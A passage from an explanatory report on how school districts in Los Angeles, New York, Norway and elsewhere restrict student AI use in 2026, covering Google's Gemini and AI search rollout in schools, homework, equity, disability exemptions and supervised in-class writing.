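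Los Angeles has the strictest rule in the table, but its officials call the moratorium temporary, and a school board member who took part in the AI committee's first meeting said she looked forward to helpful applications. The age limits elsewhere are a rough substitute for waiting until students have learned the basics, which they do at different ages in different subjects.

### Google and the difficulty of switching AI off

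Districts found it hard to enforce even limited restrictions. Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that AI is now built into search engines, design software such as Canva, and translation and read-aloud tools. A district can block ChatGPT's website, but it cannot block every product that contains a language model without losing much of its other software.

In August 2026 Google turned on Gemini for many pupils who use Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork. The principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio told Education Week that he had learned of it from a news story. His school keeps Gemini off because most of its teachers have no training in it. In response to such complaints, Google said that it had given schools notice and that administrators could turn Gemini off.

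Administrators had less control over search. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* reports that the AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments its researchers tried. A survey cited in PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children* found that three-quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 read the AI summaries in search results. A pupil in Los Angeles could therefore lose access to every chatbot in September and still get an AI answer by typing the question into a search box.

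In early November, Google announced that it would turn off Gemini and its search engine by default in schools. From January, administrators will be able to turn either back on, but search will always include AI. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) describes a further change, in which search for schools will by default guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. If this worked as intended, it would satisfy the mildest version of the case against AI, but it would not satisfy the districts' bans. Lila Byock, who founded the Los Angeles parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, called the decision "bullying". Chris Phillips, a Google vice president, said that search and AI are "deeply integrated".

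Los Angeles officials then found a way to remove the summaries from school devices, probably by using another company's software. Parents had raised the issue at a meeting of the board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and the summaries were gone by Monday, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Fairfax County in Virginia has built its own browser plug-in to remove them, and other districts are considering different search engines. Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles board member, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage", according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026). Google could still block these workarounds, so the districts' control over search depends partly on a company that wants them to use its AI.

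### Does a school ban reach homework?

Krueger argues that bans push AI use "beyond school safeguards" without reducing harm. Many educators told Axios that they have no way to stop students from using ChatGPT on their own devices (*Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing*, 2025). Los Angeles has no rule for personal devices yet, although its technology staff can track what students do on them while logged into a school account.

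A ban that applies only at school removes AI from lessons but leaves it available for homework, which is a serious problem if the ban rests on the practice argument. In the Chinese and American school records, the signs of outsourcing come from homework and other unsupervised work. The best results for AI come from lessons in which a teacher or the software directed its use.

A related weakness of the age limits is that they are strictest for the children who seem least likely to outsource their work to AI. On the American maths platform ALEKS, signs of copying were much stronger in high school than in middle school, and undetectable in Grade 5. Outsourcing therefore seems most common at the ages when Norway and New York begin to allow AI. For younger children, the ban mainly affects software that schools chose for them, such as the reading programme Amira Learning. Some of that software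 may have been useful, as the non-randomized studies of Coursemojo suggest.

Supporters of the bans reasonably reply that children who never use a chatbot in class may be slower to see it as a normal way to do schoolwork, and that parents may find it easier to forbid chatbots at home if the school does too. Many pupils also do their homework on a school laptop, where the block still applies. Nobody has measured how much these effects reduce copying.

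AI companies could do more than schools about personal devices. During China's college entrance exam in June 2025, several companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, disabled the feature that lets chatbots read photographs of questions. This applied to phones that schools could not control, but it also removed the feature for everyone else. People may tolerate that for a few days of exams but not every evening for homework.

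### Unequal access, AI skills and disabled pupils

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise and once led Chicago's schools, called New York's policy a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects middle- and upper-income children to learn to use AI at home, and poor children to suffer if schools do not teach them.

His argument assumes that AI use at home does more good than harm. If better-off teenagers mostly use it to finish homework faster, they may be the ones who learn less. The argument is stronger for supervised AI tutoring at school, because wealthy parents can pay for a human tutor and poor parents usually cannot. But access alone may not close the gap between students. In the Turkish experiment, the gap narrowed only while students had the chatbot.

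Brizard and the New York officials agree that older students need some knowledge of AI but disagree about how much and how early. Samuels wants to prepare older students "carefully and deliberately" for a world where AI is part of daily life. The city's compulsory lessons total 90 minutes, which is enough time to explain why chatbots make mistakes but not for students to practise checking their answers. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, supports the policy but wants career students to have more than an hour a week with AI tools.

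Children probably do not need years of practice to operate a chatbot, since most teenagers learned without lessons. Judging its answers is harder, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that this depends largely on knowing the subject. Lessons in history and mathematics therefore prepare students to use AI even if teachers never mention it. Schools can also teach AI's weaknesses without giving each pupil an account, for example by having a class find the mistakes in a printed answer.

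New York exempts assistive technology that a disabled pupil receives under a formal plan, which the city must provide by law whatever its AI policy. On its policy page, the city also promises disabled pupils and English learners continued access to other tools they need. This matters because software that reads text aloud or translates it increasingly contains generative AI. A pupil who struggles to read but has no diagnosis is in a weaker position, because the family must first persuade the school that the tool is necessary. The practice argument supports these exemptions when the tool does something other than the skill being taught. For example, text-to-speech lets a blind pupil study history, but in a reading test it would do part of the task.

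Several parents' and teachers' groups think the restrictions are too weak. The AI Moratorium Coalition in New York, which wanted two years without any AI in classrooms, welcomed the policy as a first step but objects to the high school pilots and the lack of measures for judging AI tools. The second objection is well founded, because the city's standard software review covers privacy and security but not yet whether a product helps pupils learn. Kelly Clancy, who leads another parents' group, says high school students will be "guinea pigs for big tech". In Chicago, about half the candidates in November's school board election had pledged to seek a three-year moratorium, according to *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026). Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, objects to how New York made its decision, saying parents "were promised a voice"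 and learned of the policy afterwards.

### Supervised exams and writing in class

Schools can also protect practice by changing where students do assessed work. In Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S*, three members of Norway's parliament proposed that every school have a secure browser for written assessments throughout the year. The browser would prevent students from opening other programs, so they could type essays at school without AI, even if they used it at home. The members also proposed that the government change the format of exams.

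Supervised exams make marks trustworthy again, but they do not guarantee that students will practise. The Chinese students faced closed-book exams every month, and many still rushed through their homework with AI. The economics students in Massachusetts did not do measurably worse with AI, but they were taking an advanced university course with clear rules on its use. A distant exam probably gives younger students little reason to struggle through their homework.

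Having students write and solve problems in class protects practice more directly, because the teacher can see them doing it. It also helps prevent copying from older siblings and websites, and schools can do it without an agreement with Google. Short, frequent quizzes without notes also give students retrieval practice.

The main drawback is lost time. A class that spends one of its five weekly lessons on unaided writing has a fifth less time for teaching and discussion. Teachers can recover some of it by moving reading or explanations to homework, where a chatbot's help does less harm than it does with an essay or a set of equations. But a student who has to research a question for three weeks, write 3,000 words and revise them cannot do it all under supervision, and a timed essay exercises only part of that skill. Teachers can ask for notes and drafts, or question students about their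 argument, though ten-minute conversations with a class of thirty take five hours.

Classroom writing and a school ban can also work together, because the ban keeps AI out of lessons and writing in class gives students practice that a ban cannot ensure at home. If a school has to choose, the evidence on outsourcing favours regular unaided work in class over a device ban that leaves homework and marking unchanged. No trial has compared the two. A district could run one by randomly assigning some schools to move graded writing into class and others only to block AI, then giving all students the same unaided test at the end of the year.
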